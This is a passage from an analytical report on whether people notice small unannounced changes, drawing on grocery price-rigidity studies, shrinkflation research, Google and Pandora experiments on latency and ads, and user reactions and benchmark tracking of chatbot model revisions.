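Even if the changes are real, they may have nothing to do with attention. The business-cycle study by Levy and colleagues is the best attempt to find out whether they do. It uses the Dominick's data and covers the months when national unemployment peaked, as well as the recession and the low-unemployment months mentioned earlier.

| Period | Average US unemployment | Average asymmetry threshold |
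| --- | --- | --- |
| August 1990 to March 1991 (recession) | 6.3% | 0.6 cents |
| February to September 1992 (highest unemployment) | 7.6% | 3.6 cents |
| September 1996 to April 1997 (lowest unemployment) | 4.8% | 10.3 cents |

They also used the months when unemployment peaked in Chicago itself. Across all categories, the threshold was higher in the low-unemployment period in 62 of 75 comparisons. Removing temporary sales made little difference. Inflation can't explain the result either, since it was higher in the recession and when unemployment peaked.

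The first two rows don't fit the idea that unemployment makes shoppers attentive, though, because the threshold was lower in the recession than in 1992, when unemployment peaked. A recession may worry people in ways that the unemployment rate doesn't capture. Dominick's may also have changed how it set prices over the years, since the thresholds rise in order of date. Ling reports that business cycles mattered in the newer data too, but the yearly figures don't fit this pattern well, because the threshold was 30 cents in 2011, when US unemployment was still around 9 percent.

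In *Asymmetric Wholesale Pricing*, the study of manufacturers mentioned earlier, Ray, Chen and colleagues (2006) found that small rises also outnumbered small cuts in the wholesale prices Dominick's paid. They attribute this to retailers' cost of changing shelf prices rather than to shoppers' inattention.

If Dominick's costs went up in small steps and came down in large ones, a store that simply passed its costs on would make more small price rises than small cuts, even if customers noticed every change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this possibility, which a referee suggested. The two explanations are also hard to reconcile, although the same four economists proposed both using the same chain's data. In one, Dominick's found it too expensive to respond to small changes in its costs, and in the other, it was constantly adjusting prices by a cent or two. Both could be true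 of different products, or at different times, but the counts alone don't show which.

The wholesale figures have their own measurement problem, because they give the average cost of the stock on hand. Suppose a store has 100 boxes that cost $2.00 each. If the supplier's price falls by 20 cents and the store buys 300 more, the average cost falls by 15 cents. If the price rises by 20 cents and the store buys only 25 more, the average rises by four cents, with further small rises as the store replaces the old stock. Equal changes in the supplier's price would then look like large cuts and small rises. Ray and colleagues conclude in their technical appendix that this problem doesn't explain their results, but they had no actual wholesale prices to check against.

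### Frequency is not profit

None of these studies observed whether shoppers noticed a change, or compared a store's profits with what it would have earned without the change. The claim that stores profit from unnoticed rises is inferred from how often they make small ones. This inference has some support, since supermarkets are experienced at setting prices and would presumably drop a practice that lost money. It is weaker because not every store follows the practice.

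Counting changes can also mislead. One store might raise a price by a cent a week from $2.50 to $2.60, then cut it back to $2.50 and start again. Another might lower the price by a cent a week from $2.60 to $2.50, then raise it by ten cents and start again. All of the first store's small changes are rises and all of the second's are cuts, yet both charge the same average price. If sales don't depend on the direction of the last change, the stores make the same profit. The first makes more only if customers respond to the large cut and overlook the small rises, which still needs to be shown.

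Ling estimates that an extra 17 cents on an average grocery basket of $34.50, or about half a percent, could raise profits by as much as 28 percent, since grocers keep only about 1.7 percent of sales as profit before tax. This assumes that every basket brings in the full 17 cents and that no one buys less as a result. The estimate is a fair illustration of how thin grocery margins are, but it is not a measured rise in profits. Ling and colleagues are similarly careful in their 2025 paper, writing that retailers "could boost their profits" this way.

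Sales figures would help test whether shoppers ignore small price changes. If they do, the quantity sold should stay flat after a two-cent rise and fall noticeably after a 30-cent one, by more than the difference in size would explain. The Nielsen data include quantities as well as prices, so researchers could check this directly.

### What the theory can still rule out

If more small rises than small cuts is evidence of inattention, and the reverse is evidence of obfuscation, then almost no pricing pattern would count against the idea that stores exploit their customers' limited attention. Even equal numbers could mean that customers happen to be alert. Chakraborty and colleagues concede that several kinds of pricing would fit obfuscation, so obfuscation doesn't predict any one of them. Ling also admits being unable to "sort between the different explanations".

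The two accounts differ on what should accompany the small changes. A store that relies on customers not noticing small rises has no reason to draw attention to its prices that week, and the rises should be profitable by themselves. For obfuscation to work, the store must make large rises elsewhere in the store at about the same time and give the small cuts some publicity. Many small cuts with neither large rises nor publicity would be evidence against obfuscation. Both accounts imply that the imbalance should shrink when customers start watching prices more closely, whether small rises or small cuts had been more common.

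Predicting in advance whether small rises or small cuts will be more common would help most. Ling found that the direction was related to how often people buy a product, how expensive the category is, and whether the store relies on temporary sales or steady low prices. Researchers could test whether those relationships hold in another country or decade.

Counts of unannounced model changes call for the same caution. They would be more informative if researchers first predicted which developers would show which pattern, then recorded the size and timing of each change and how users responded.

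## Experiments and field studies of unannounced changes in goods and online services

Price records show what stores do, but not how customers react. Economists and online companies have measured customers' reactions when the product changes and the price stays about the same, such as when an ice cream carton shrinks, a baker uses less salt, a search engine slows down by a fraction of a second, or a radio service plays more ads. These cases resemble a silent revision of an AI model more closely than a price rise does.

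### Smaller packages at the same price

Shrinkflation means making a package smaller without a matching cut in price. Çakır and Balagtas (2014), in *Consumer Response to Package Downsizing*, studied it in Chicago, where most ice cream brands replaced their 64-ounce cartons with smaller ones between 1998 and 2007. They used data from more than 600 households, according to strategy+business' *I Scream, You Scream (But Only When the Price Goes Up)*. On a poster about the research, Çakır and Balagtas show that one national brand's average carton shrank from 62.5 ounces in 2000 to 56 in 2004 while its price rose from $3.33 to $3.38, an increase of about 13 percent per ounce.

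The poster gives a price elasticity of -0.5 and a size elasticity of 0.12, so buyers responded about a quarter as strongly to size as to price. At those elasticities, a brand that cuts its carton from 64 to 56 ounces would lose 1.5 percent of its purchases. Raising the price by 14 percent, which increases the cost per ounce by the same amount, would lose it 7 percent. These figures come from a statistical model of how households choose between brands, since nobody assigned carton sizes at random.

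*Shrinkflation and Consumer Demand* (Janssen and Kasinger, 2025) covers almost the whole American grocery market, using sales records from up to 50,000 stores between 2010 and 2020. It counts a product as downsized if a store permanently replaced it with an equivalent product up to 25 percent smaller. Downsized products made up 1.89 percent of sales and upsized ones 0.35 percent. The price per unit of volume was about 12 percent higher in the year after a reduction than in the year before.

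A 12 percent reduction in the size of a $2.50 product removes 30 cents' worth. At Dominick's, small price rises outnumbered small price cuts only for changes of up to about 11 cents. If inattention explains both patterns, shoppers overlook much larger changes in size than in price.

Across all products in Janssen and Kasinger's model, a 1 percent price rise reduced sales by 1.19 percent, and a 1 percent size cut reduced them by 0.56 percent. Buyers responded quite strongly when a package grew (an elasticity of 0.77) and hardly at all when it shrank. Janssen and Kasinger think firms draw attention to size increases and hide reductions, as the retail theory predicts for improvements and cuts in quality.

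They also found that sales of downsized products rose by 6 percent in the following year, but sales of upsized products rose by 15 percent, so the increase should not be credited to the smaller package. Perhaps firms tend to redesign products that are already doing well. *Shrinkflation* (2024), a study of 457 cases in Dutch supermarkets, likewise found higher sales after downsizing, especially when the change was subtle.

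### Did buyers miss the change or not mind it?

If shoppers cared only about the price per ounce, the gap between their price and size elasticities would measure their inattention to size. The shoppers Janssen and Kasinger studied gave size a little under half the attention they gave price, by the reasoning in *Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities*.

Some people may prefer a smaller carton to a more expensive one. *Does Shrinkflation Harm Consumers?* simulates the choices of American ice cream buyers and finds that households at every income level are better off with the smaller carton than with an equivalent price rise. The average gain is about 1 percent of the retail price. A family that usually throws away the last few spoonfuls loses little when the carton shrinks, and would have no reason to switch brands even if it had read the label.

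Black pepper provides a cleaner test. In 2015 McCormick cut the contents of one of its pepper tins from four ounces to three, at first without changing the tin's size. Chicago Booth Review's *Do Shoppers Notice Shrinkflation?* (2024) describes how Ian Meeker and Jakob von Ditfurth compared sales in stores that stocked both versions. Over five weeks, customers bought slightly more of the smaller one, although it cost the same. It's hard to see why anyone who had compared the labels would do that. Meeker and von Ditfurth estimate that McCormick's market share would have fallen by as much as 8 percent if every buyer had noticed. In their model, even fully attentive buyers care more about price than weight, so inattention is only part of the explanation.

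Some buyers found out about such changes. McCormick paid $2.5 million in 2020 to settle a class action over the empty space in its packages. The ice cream maker Dreyer's received several thousand complaints about its smaller cartons, according to the trade publication Packaging Strategies. Its rival Blue Bell ran television commercials making fun of brands that had downsized. A competitor can gain by pointing out a change that customers would otherwise miss.

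A smaller package is most like a shorter answer from an AI model. A weaker model is more like "skimpflation", in which a company switches to cheaper ingredients and keeps the price the same. Retail Brew's *Why ‘skimpflation’ irks consumers more than ‘shrinkflation’ or price hikes* reports that 54.1 percent of consumers who noticed a drop in quality switched brands, compared with 44.3 percent of those who noticed a smaller package. These percentages leave out consumers who noticed no change, and people who switched may be more likely to remember why. *Shrinkflation Aversion* (Evangelidis, 2024) examines when people consider a smaller package more unfair than an equivalent price rise. A company that hides a cut may therefore keep more customers at first but anger them more if they discover it.

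### Less salt in bread

Unnoticed changes can also benefit customers. Health authorities want people to eat less salt, but bakers worry that bread with less salt won't sell. *A Successful Pilot Experiment of Salt Reduction in Tunisian Bread* describes a program in the city of Bizerte that reduced added salt by 35 percent over three years, to 1.1 percent, without consumers detecting it. If the bakers had spread the reduction evenly, each month's bread would have had about 1.2 percent less salt than the previous month's. The salt content of British white bread fell from 1.22 to 1.00 percent between 2001 and 2011 under a voluntary program.

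*Voluntary Food Reformulation Initiatives Failed to Reduce the Salt Content of Artisanal Breads in Greece* cites other studies in which gradual salt reductions of 10 to more than 50 percent often went undetected, and says that people's tastes adapt as the salt content falls.

Bread eaters therefore seem to compare each loaf with recent ones, and their standard changes as the recipe does. This gives some support to the earlier suggestion that a chatbot user's impression of quality may gradually shift as the answers change.

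People's reactions to reduced salt also depend on the type of bread. In *Is a Consumer Perception of Salt Modification a Sensory or a Behavioural Phenomenon?*, reducing salt did not significantly affect how much people liked white bread, but a 15 percent reduction made them like multigrain bread less. Similarly, a change to a chatbot might annoy people who use it for programming but not people who use it for recipes.

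People in Bizerte got healthier bread and could taste no difference. A developer could have equally good reasons to revise a model gradually and without announcement, such as making a chatbot flatter its users a little less each month. A company's silence about a change is therefore weak evidence that the change was against its customers' interests.

### Search results that arrive a little late

*Speed Matters for Google Web Search* (Brutlag, 2009) reports experiments in which Google delayed some users' search results by up to 400 milliseconds and compared them with users who got results at the normal speed. People generally can't tell a search delayed by 400 milliseconds from an ordinary one, but the users with delayed results searched less.

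Google found that delaying search results by 100 milliseconds reduced daily searches per user by 0.20 percent over four weeks. In its six-week experiments, a 200-millisecond delay reduced them by 0.29 percent and a 400-millisecond delay by 0.59 percent, so doubling the delay about doubled the loss. If users noticed only delays above some threshold, short delays would have caused no loss and longer ones a sudden loss. Google found no effect from a 50-millisecond delay, but a proportional loss would have been only about 0.1 percent, which may have been too small to measure. These results fit the theory that people respond to part of every change better than the theory that they ignore all small changes.

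Brutlag tracked the users who had been in the experiment from the beginning to see whether their response grew. Google recognized them by their cookies (small files that a website stores in a browser). The drop in searches was about two-thirds larger in the second three weeks than in the first. After Google removed the 400-millisecond delay, those users still made 0.21 percent fewer searches over the next five weeks.

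That last result is the most informative. During the delay, people might have searched less simply because each search took longer. Once normal speed returned, only their earlier experience could have made them search less than the comparison group. They had apparently formed a habit of using Google slightly less, and it took more than a few days to wear off.

### Separating what users learn from what they see

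Google's advertising researchers later turned this comparison into a standard method. They wanted to know whether people who see many ads, or poor ones, gradually become less willing to click on any. An ordinary A/B test, which shows two randomly chosen groups different versions of a product, can't easily measure this, because a page with more ads gets a different number of clicks from the first day, and the effect of what people learn over time is usually much smaller than this immediate effect.

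*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) describes two ways to measure the long-term effects of a change, one of which is to show a group of users the new version for several months and then give everyone the same page again. Any remaining difference between that group and the other users must come from what the group experienced earlier. The drawback is that Google has to wait until the end of the experiment for an answer.

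The other solution gives daily results. Google chooses a fresh random set of users each day, shows them the new version for that day only, and compares them with people who have had it for weeks. Both sets see the same page, so a difference in their clicks reflects only their history. For ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, users' willingness to click moved gradually toward a new level, roughly along the curve

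$$U(t) = U_{\infty}\,(1 - e^{-\lambda t})$$

where $U_{\infty}$ is the eventual change and $\lambda$ is the speed at which users learn. The studies usually lasted about three months.

Because of these results, Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say was good for both users and the business. The full conference paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), attributes users' willingness to click mainly to the quality of the ads they had seen before. Few of those users can have known that Google had adjusted its ads, so hardly any would have credited it with the improvement. Google still profited, although the simple retail theory predicts that such improvements lose money.

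Cookies track people imperfectly, because anyone who clears them looks like a new user. For its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), Google kept users in the same group for 78 days and repeated the analysis with only those whose cookies or accounts were older than the experiment.

### Twenty-one months of extra ads

The longest of these experiments took place at Pandora, an American internet radio service that is free to listeners who accept ads. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, analyzed almost 35 million listeners from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora assigned nine groups, each with 1 percent of its listeners, to different combinations of ad breaks per hour and ads per break. Another 10 percent formed a control group with the usual schedule. Pandora assigned listeners by account, so they stayed in the same group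 throughout. It phased in the changes over six weeks in case a sudden increase was jarring.

The group with the most ads heard an average of 5.0 an hour, and the group with the fewest heard 2.7. In the final month, the group with the most ads listened about 2.9 percent less than the control group, and the group with the fewest listened 1.8 percent more. Across the nine groups, listening fell almost linearly as ads increased, by about 2.1 percent for each extra ad per hour. The experiment found no range of changes that listeners ignored, but it could have missed a narrow one because most groups' ad loads differed from the usual one by 12 percent or more.

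Listeners responded slowly, and the gap between the groups widened for a year before settling after 12 to 15 months. Goli and colleagues suggest that people gradually learned how good the service now was and adjusted their habits. About 82 percent of the lost listening came from people who used Pandora on fewer days or stopped altogether. When people did open it, they listened for almost as long as before. A similar pattern among chatbot users would be easy to miss, because every conversation could look normal while people came back slightly less often.

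For each extra ad per hour, another 0.34 percent of listeners had stopped using Pandora by the final month, and another 0.14 percent had the ad-free subscription, which cost $4.99 a month.

Some listeners may have noticed that there were more ads, since they heard every one. Neither Brutlag nor Goli and colleagues surveyed users about what they had noticed, and neither describes notifying them of the changes. The retail argument requires behavior to stay the same, but users of both search and radio changed theirs.

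Random assignment was essential at Pandora. Goli and colleagues also tried to estimate the effect from the control group alone, by comparing listeners who happened to hear more ads with those who heard fewer, and found a loss of 3.5 percent per extra ad. Adjusting for age, location and past listening raised the estimate to 6.3 percent, and a more sophisticated method raised it to 11.5 percent, more than five times the experimental result. One reason is that advertisers limit how often a person hears the same ad, so heavy listeners run out of ads. Heavy listening therefore lowered the ad load, while a lower ad load also increased listening. An outsider who compares chatbot users without randomizing them could make equally large errors.

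### What a short test would miss

| Change | Early response | Later response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search results 200 ms slower (Brutlag) | 0.22% fewer searches in weeks 1–3 | 0.36% fewer in weeks 4–6 |
| Search results 400 ms slower (Brutlag) | 0.44% fewer searches in weeks 1–3 | 0.74% fewer in weeks 4–6 |
| 10% more ads per hour (Goli and colleagues) | About 0.2% less listening after a month | About 0.7% less after 21 months |

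A short A/B test may detect these effects, as Google's did within weeks of introducing delays. The greater danger is that a company mistakes the early effect for the final one and concludes that the change is profitable. Goli and colleagues calculate that a test lasting a month or two could have underestimated the long-run effect by a factor of three. A smaller company might detect nothing, because finding an effect a third as large requires nine times as many users.

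Suppose the response to a revision follows Hohnhold and colleagues' curve and is 95 percent complete after a year. It would be only 22 percent complete after one month and 53 percent complete after three. In the earlier subscription example, a saving of 60 cents paid off as long as monthly cancellations stayed below 4.3 percent. A one-month test might find that cancellations had risen from 4.0 to 4.1 percent. The developer would go ahead, and a year later the rate could be above 4.4 percent.

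Decisions about paying may settle faster than habits of use. Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) report a second Pandora experiment, with more than seven million users over 18 months, in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*. Listening again took over a year to stabilize, but the number of subscriptions stabilized in less than six months. A chatbot developer that cares mainly about subscriptions might therefore need a test of six months rather than a year. (The Pandora subscribers were paying to escape the ads, though, and a chatbot subscriber who cancels is doing something rather different.)

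The second experiment also raises the possibility that a company could make different changes for different users. Goli, Reiley and Zhang calculate that Pandora could earn 7 percent more from subscriptions, without losing advertising profit, by choosing which listeners hear more ads. Listeners would be about 2 percent worse off on average. A developer could do something similar by adjusting reasoning effort for each user, and an outside tester with a single account would see only one version.

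### How chatbots differ from bread, search and radio

People eat bread for its taste, so if they can't taste a difference, they have lost little or nothing. Much of a chatbot's value depends on things users can't check on the spot, such as whether a contract summary leaves out an important clause. They may accept a worse answer without noticing and discover the mistake weeks later, or never. Users could therefore react even less to some harmful revisions than to a search delay.

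The financial consequences also differ. Google loses ad revenue as soon as people search less. A chatbot subscriber who asks fewer questions pays the same fee and costs less to serve, so the developer benefits from the lower use until that person cancels. A developer that measures satisfaction by the number of messages could also misread the result, since some messages may be repeat questions after a poor answer.

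It can be hard to tell which direction of a change is worse for users. Stanford GSB's *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes a 2017 experiment in which a search engine showed half of nearly three million users fewer prominent ads for two months. Goli and colleagues cite the finding that people used the search engine more when ads were more prominent, possibly because the ads contained useful information. Shorter chatbot answers could likewise please some users and frustrate others, so the average effect could be near zero even if many people reacted.

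Pandora could wait 21 months because it held the treatment steady. Chatbots rarely stay the same that long. OpenAI changed the Standard thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking twice within 25 days, so users could hardly have finished adjusting to the first change before the second arrived. A developer that makes such frequent changes can't measure the long-run effect of each one separately, but it can measure their combined effect by leaving some users out of all of them. Facebook keeps such a holdout group to measure the combined effect of the thousands of A/B tests it runs every day, according to Collis in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. A chatbot developer would have to keep some subscribers on an old version for a year or more, even as competitors released better chatbots.

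## What reviews, posts and chat logs show about users noticing

Outside researchers can't keep some ChatGPT users on an old version, but they can read what users write about a new one. The best-documented reaction followed a hard-to-miss change on August 7, 2025, when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which had been the default model for 451 days.

### The removal of GPT-4o

Protests began within hours. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between August 6 and 14. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or friend, and 13 percent described depending on it for work. Many people also objected to losing the choice of model, which Lai concludes helped turn private complaints into a collective protest.

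These users knew that something had changed, but not necessarily what. In an August 8 update reproduced by Willison (2025), OpenAI said that the software choosing between GPT-5's models had broken for part of the previous day, making GPT-5 seem "way dumber". Users who were disappointed with GPT-5 on its first day may have been reacting to the new model, the fault or both. Users also called GPT-4o's successors "cold" and "soulless". *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested such claims and concluded that the models differed in something other than empathy.

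OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers, then retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with two weeks' notice. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) tracked the hashtag through both removals and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting spiked at the first removal and was highest around the final retirement.

Between those peaks, OpenAI made a change that was closer to a silent revision. On September 2, 2025, it announced that ChatGPT might send some sensitive conversations to a different model from the one the user had picked. On September 27, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the switch could happen mid-chat. About 8 percent of the posts that Wu could interpret were mainly about routing, safety mechanisms and similar adjustments. Since OpenAI had already announced the routing, we can't tell from those posts how many people would have noticed it unprompted.

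OpenAI (2026) said in its retirement notice for GPT-4o that it had restored the model after feedback from "a subset of Plus and Pro users" who liked its warmth or needed more time to switch. By January 2026, only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day. A small group can evidently change a company's plans. The 0.1 percent figure is a poor measure of how many people missed GPT-4o in August 2025, because free users couldn't select it and others may have got used to its replacement.

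### Reddit's response to 35 releases

Rahimzadeh, Zhauniarovich and Zannettou (2026), in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement*, studied model releases more generally. They collected 668,063 posts from 20 Reddit communities between October 2022 and December 2025 and used a language model to classify them as positive, neutral or negative. They compared the share of each before and after 35 releases, using periods of 25 to 131 days depending on the company.

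The mix shifted significantly after only 17 of the 35.

| Release | Positive posts (percentage points) | Negative posts (percentage points) | Significant shift? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | -3.5 | +10.3 | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 | +3.1 | -4.3 | Yes |
| Claude 4 | +5.3 | -10.5 | Yes |
| Claude 4.1 | -0.5 | +6.4 | Yes |
| Claude 3.7 | +0.3 | -0.5 | No |
| Gemini 2.0 | +0.1 | +0.5 | No |
| Grok 4 | -0.1 | -0.8 | No |

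Reddit users noticed Gemini 2.0, which Google advertised as a new model, but the overall sentiment of their posts stayed the same, perhaps because praise and criticism canceled out. Tracking sentiment therefore detects even large changes poorly, and an unannounced 5 percent cut in answer length would be unlikely to show up. With as many posts as Rahimzadeh and colleagues had around GPT-5, the share of negative posts would have to change by about two percentage points to give an 80 percent chance of detection. With the smaller number of posts they had around Claude 3.7, it would have to change by five or six points.

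A release can also change who is posting. Posts about DeepSeek's models rose from 119 in the 25 days before its R1 model appeared to 2,253 in the 25 days after. Many of the later posts came from newcomers who couldn't reach the overloaded service. The share of negative posts rose by 16 percentage points, but few of the newcomers can have been comparing R1 with an earlier DeepSeek model.

Rahimzadeh and colleagues trace most of the extra negativity about Claude 4.1 to new weekly usage limits and to a bug that Anthropic acknowledged had lowered quality from August 28 to 31, 2025. Some users still reported a decline after Anthropic had marked the bug as fixed. At the launch, one user had already urged others to save screenshots as proof for when the company quietly made the model worse. The posts don't show whether the later complaints arose because the repair was incomplete or because people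 had begun to blame ordinary mistakes on a hidden change.

### App reviews and the version problem

App stores attach a version number to each review, which seems to solve the problem of timing. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) used these numbers to study 210,840 Google Play reviews of the companion chatbot Character AI from May 2023 to September 2025. It calculated each version's average rating and called a change of more than 0.3 stars from the previous version a "shock".

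The average change between versions was also about 0.3 stars, so a shock is a larger-than-average change. Some of these changes may be due to chance. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 stars and two successive versions have 32 reviews each, their average ratings will typically differ by 0.3 stars even if users like both versions equally. With thousands of reviews per version, the averages would vary far less.

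About a quarter of the reviews gave one or two stars. Munira and Manikonda found only modest differences in emotional language between negative reviews of shock versions and those of other versions. Common phrases included "bring back old c.ai" and "worse every update", but a complaint about every update doesn't help identify which one made the app worse.

The version number also refers to the phone app, while the model runs on the company's servers. The company can change the model without releasing a new version of the app, and a new version may only fix the login screen. An unannounced change to the model could therefore happen between app releases, and the average rating for that app version would combine ratings from before and after the change.

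### What people type after a switch

Chat logs have an advantage over reviews because they include people who never complain. Zhu, Rzeszotarski and Mimno (2026), in *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity*, analyzed about 140,000 sessions by 7,955 users of a website that offered GPT-3.5 and, from October 2023, GPT-4. They separated what users asked for from how users phrased it. Within about five sessions, a typical user settled on two to four ways of phrasing requests.

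Zhu and colleagues examined 246 people who moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. They measured how much each person's phrasing differed between sessions, with zero meaning identical texts. The differences clustered near zero in people's last few sessions with GPT-3.5. When people moved to GPT-4, the differences were mostly between 0.1 and 0.2, about as large as when people first start using a chatbot. Moving to a new model seems to make people experiment again.

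These users had chosen GPT-4 and knew they were using it. People who feel like trying a new model may also feel like trying new wording, so the result doesn't show that they noticed a difference in the answers. Developers could still use the same measure to detect a reaction to a silent revision, even if nobody complained. They would check whether phrasing suddenly became more varied only among users who received the revision.

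### Can people tell versions apart?

A test of whether people notice small changes to a model only works if they don't know which version they are using. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* describes an informal blind test from August 2025. The site showed visitors pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from each model, and asked which they preferred. The results people posted on social media were split.

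The voters chose to take part and to share their scores, so the split may not represent users in general. The test also measured preference, not detection, and a person might easily tell the two models apart but like them equally. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also different models, not slightly different versions of one.

The closest example to a model swap during normal use comes from GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as programmers type. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes how Microsoft's engineers replaced two models with one and changed how the editor displayed suggestions. They surveyed about 200 active users who had received the new version in an A/B test, and 25 replied. Twenty-two had seen no difference, three had seen an improvement and none had seen a decline.

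This suggests that a substantial change can escape most users, but 25 replies are very few. Even if the people who replied were typical, the true share who noticed something could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 31 percent. The survey also included only people with the new version, and some people with the old one might have reported an improvement too. Users of the new version dismissed about 10 percent fewer suggestions, which may mean that the change affected their behavior more than their perception, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the engineers corrected for multiple comparisons.

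No one appears to have published a blind test or a swap experiment for a small revision to a chatbot, so the claim that users don't notice such revisions is plausible but untested. The accidental cut to Extended thinking in January 2026 lasted 25 days and could have served as a natural experiment, but OpenAI didn't say in its release notes whether any users complained.

The triangle test, used in food research, could measure whether users can notice a change to a chatbot. People would see three answers to the same question, two from the old version and one from the revised version, and try to pick the odd one out. People who guessed would be right a third of the time. If one person in ten could tell the versions apart, the overall success rate would rise to 40 percent, and a test with about 400 trials would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase.

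Even this wouldn't fully reproduce everyday use. Comparing answers side by side is easier than remembering last month's, but a regular user sees hundreds of answers and may notice a pattern that isn't apparent in any single one. In March 2026, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce teasers such as "You'll never believe…". A repeated phrase like that may be much easier to notice than a 5 percent change in length, so the attention threshold could depend as much on the kind of change as on its size.

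### Complaints about models that never changed

Users often say that a chatbot has become worse when its developer has documented no change. Some of them are right, as Anthropic found with Claude Code in spring 2026. To measure how often users report a decline that did not happen, researchers need a model they know has not changed.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The study covers 1,260,967 votes from May 2023 to August 2024 in which both models were fixed, either because they were dated snapshots or because their weights were public.

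For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month from a low starting point, and averaged only 17.1 percent. It rose in all fourteen pairs that received many votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5 to 23.3 percent overall. The stronger model in each pair won about as often in 2024 as before, so people hadn't changed their minds about which answer was better but had become less willing to accept either.

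Individual voters became harsher over time, and newcomers were harsher from their first recorded vote than earlier newcomers had been. Chen, Zheng and Zhu think people's standards rose as AI in general improved. Because voters became harsher, models had to keep improving to hold the share of "both are bad" votes roughly steady. Across all the models on the site, including the new ones, that share went from 19.4 to 20.6 percent.

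Harder questions could explain some of the increase but are unlikely to explain all of it, because the study found the same increase among easy English prompts. The study had labels for each prompt's language, subject and difficulty, but not the text. Reddit shows a similar trend, with less control for who is posting. The share of posts about OpenAI's models that were negative rose from 27 to 46 percent between late 2022 and late 2025, according to Rahimzadeh and colleagues, although the models had become far more capable.

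Ordinary users may also give a chatbot harder work as they come to trust it. Zhu and colleagues didn't measure difficulty, but they found that people kept bringing new kinds of task, roughly two for every three sessions, and hardly changed how they phrased their requests. Someone who started with thank-you notes and now asks for help with a contract will probably see more mistakes. Brief instructions that worked for the notes may leave out what the contract requires.

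Chance also produces false alarms. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 percent of hard questions wrong, and each of a million users asks it 20 of them a week. The average user sees four mistakes, but about 32,000 users see at least eight, so to them the chatbot seems at least twice as bad as usual. The next week, a different 32,000 have the same experience. If one in a hundred of them posts about it, that makes about 320 complaints a week about a model that hasn't changed.

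When those people look online, they find others saying the same thing. Expectations can affect how people experience a model. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) showed this by describing the same models to some people as state-of-the-art and to others as entry-level. The description changed people's experience but not the quality of their work. Whether a model had met their expectations predicted how their opinion of it shifted, but their performance on the task did not. Reading that a chatbot has declined could plausibly have a similar effect to the entry-level label.

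The effect isn't universal. *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes* (2026) found that telling people an input device used AI raised their expectations but didn't change their usability ratings or performance. However, the task was pointing at a target, which gives immediate feedback and so leaves less room for suggestion than judging an essay does.

Even though some users always complain, a developer could spot a small rise in errors if the number of complaints were otherwise steady. In the example above, raising the error rate from 20 to 21 percent would increase the number of people with at least eight mistakes from about 32,000 to 42,000, and weekly complaints from 320 to 420. But complaints also surge when a rival releases a better model or a popular post claims that the chatbot has become lazy, so a developer could easily miss an extra hundred.

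Suppose a surge occurs in 60 percent of weeks with an unannounced revision and 50 percent of weeks without one. If a fifth of all weeks contain a revision, seeing a surge raises the probability that there was a revision that week from 20 percent to only 23 percent.

### People who don't post

Posts and reviews come from people who noticed a change, or thought they did, and cared enough to write about it, so they can't show how many others noticed nothing. Five hundred complaints might come from the only 500 people who noticed a revision, or from a tiny fraction of five million who did.

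A large number of posts is weak evidence that a view is common if the same people keep writing them. The 1,482 posts in Lai's study came from 381 accounts, and the accounts in Wu's study wrote almost ten posts each. Those posts are good evidence of why some people wanted GPT-4o back, which is what both researchers were studying. Neither sample can be used to estimate the share of ChatGPT users who felt that way.

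A study of posts would also miss people who gradually leave without realizing that anything has changed, as some of Pandora's listeners may have done. It would not show that they left or why.

A developer could fill these gaps by giving a revision to randomly chosen users, then asking both them and users who still have the old version whether the chatbot has become worse. If 30 percent of those with the revision and 27 percent of the others said yes, the revision would account for only three percentage points of the complaints. Detecting a difference that small would take about 3,500 replies from each group. Outsiders could collect that many replies, but they could not tell which version each person had.

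## Fixed tests run against programming interfaces

Outside testers with an API account can check for changes even if no user has noticed a difference. The most expensive way is to keep rerunning a benchmark. The cheapest is to request a single token, which is enough to show that the model changed but not whether it got better or worse.

### Benchmarks and the 2023 ChatGPT study

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT by repeating questions from 21 benchmarks, some monthly and some daily. The best-known study of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4.

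| Task | March | June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writing code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
| The same code with extra text removed | 52% | 70% |
| US medical licensing questions | 86.6% | 82.4% |
| Opinion questions it was willing to answer | 97.6% | 22.1% |

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* distinguishes changed behavior from lost ability, in response to the many people who took the results as proof that GPT-4 had become worse. In the coding test, for example, the June version put formatting marks around its code, which stopped the code from running. With the marks removed, the June version's code passed more often than the March version's.

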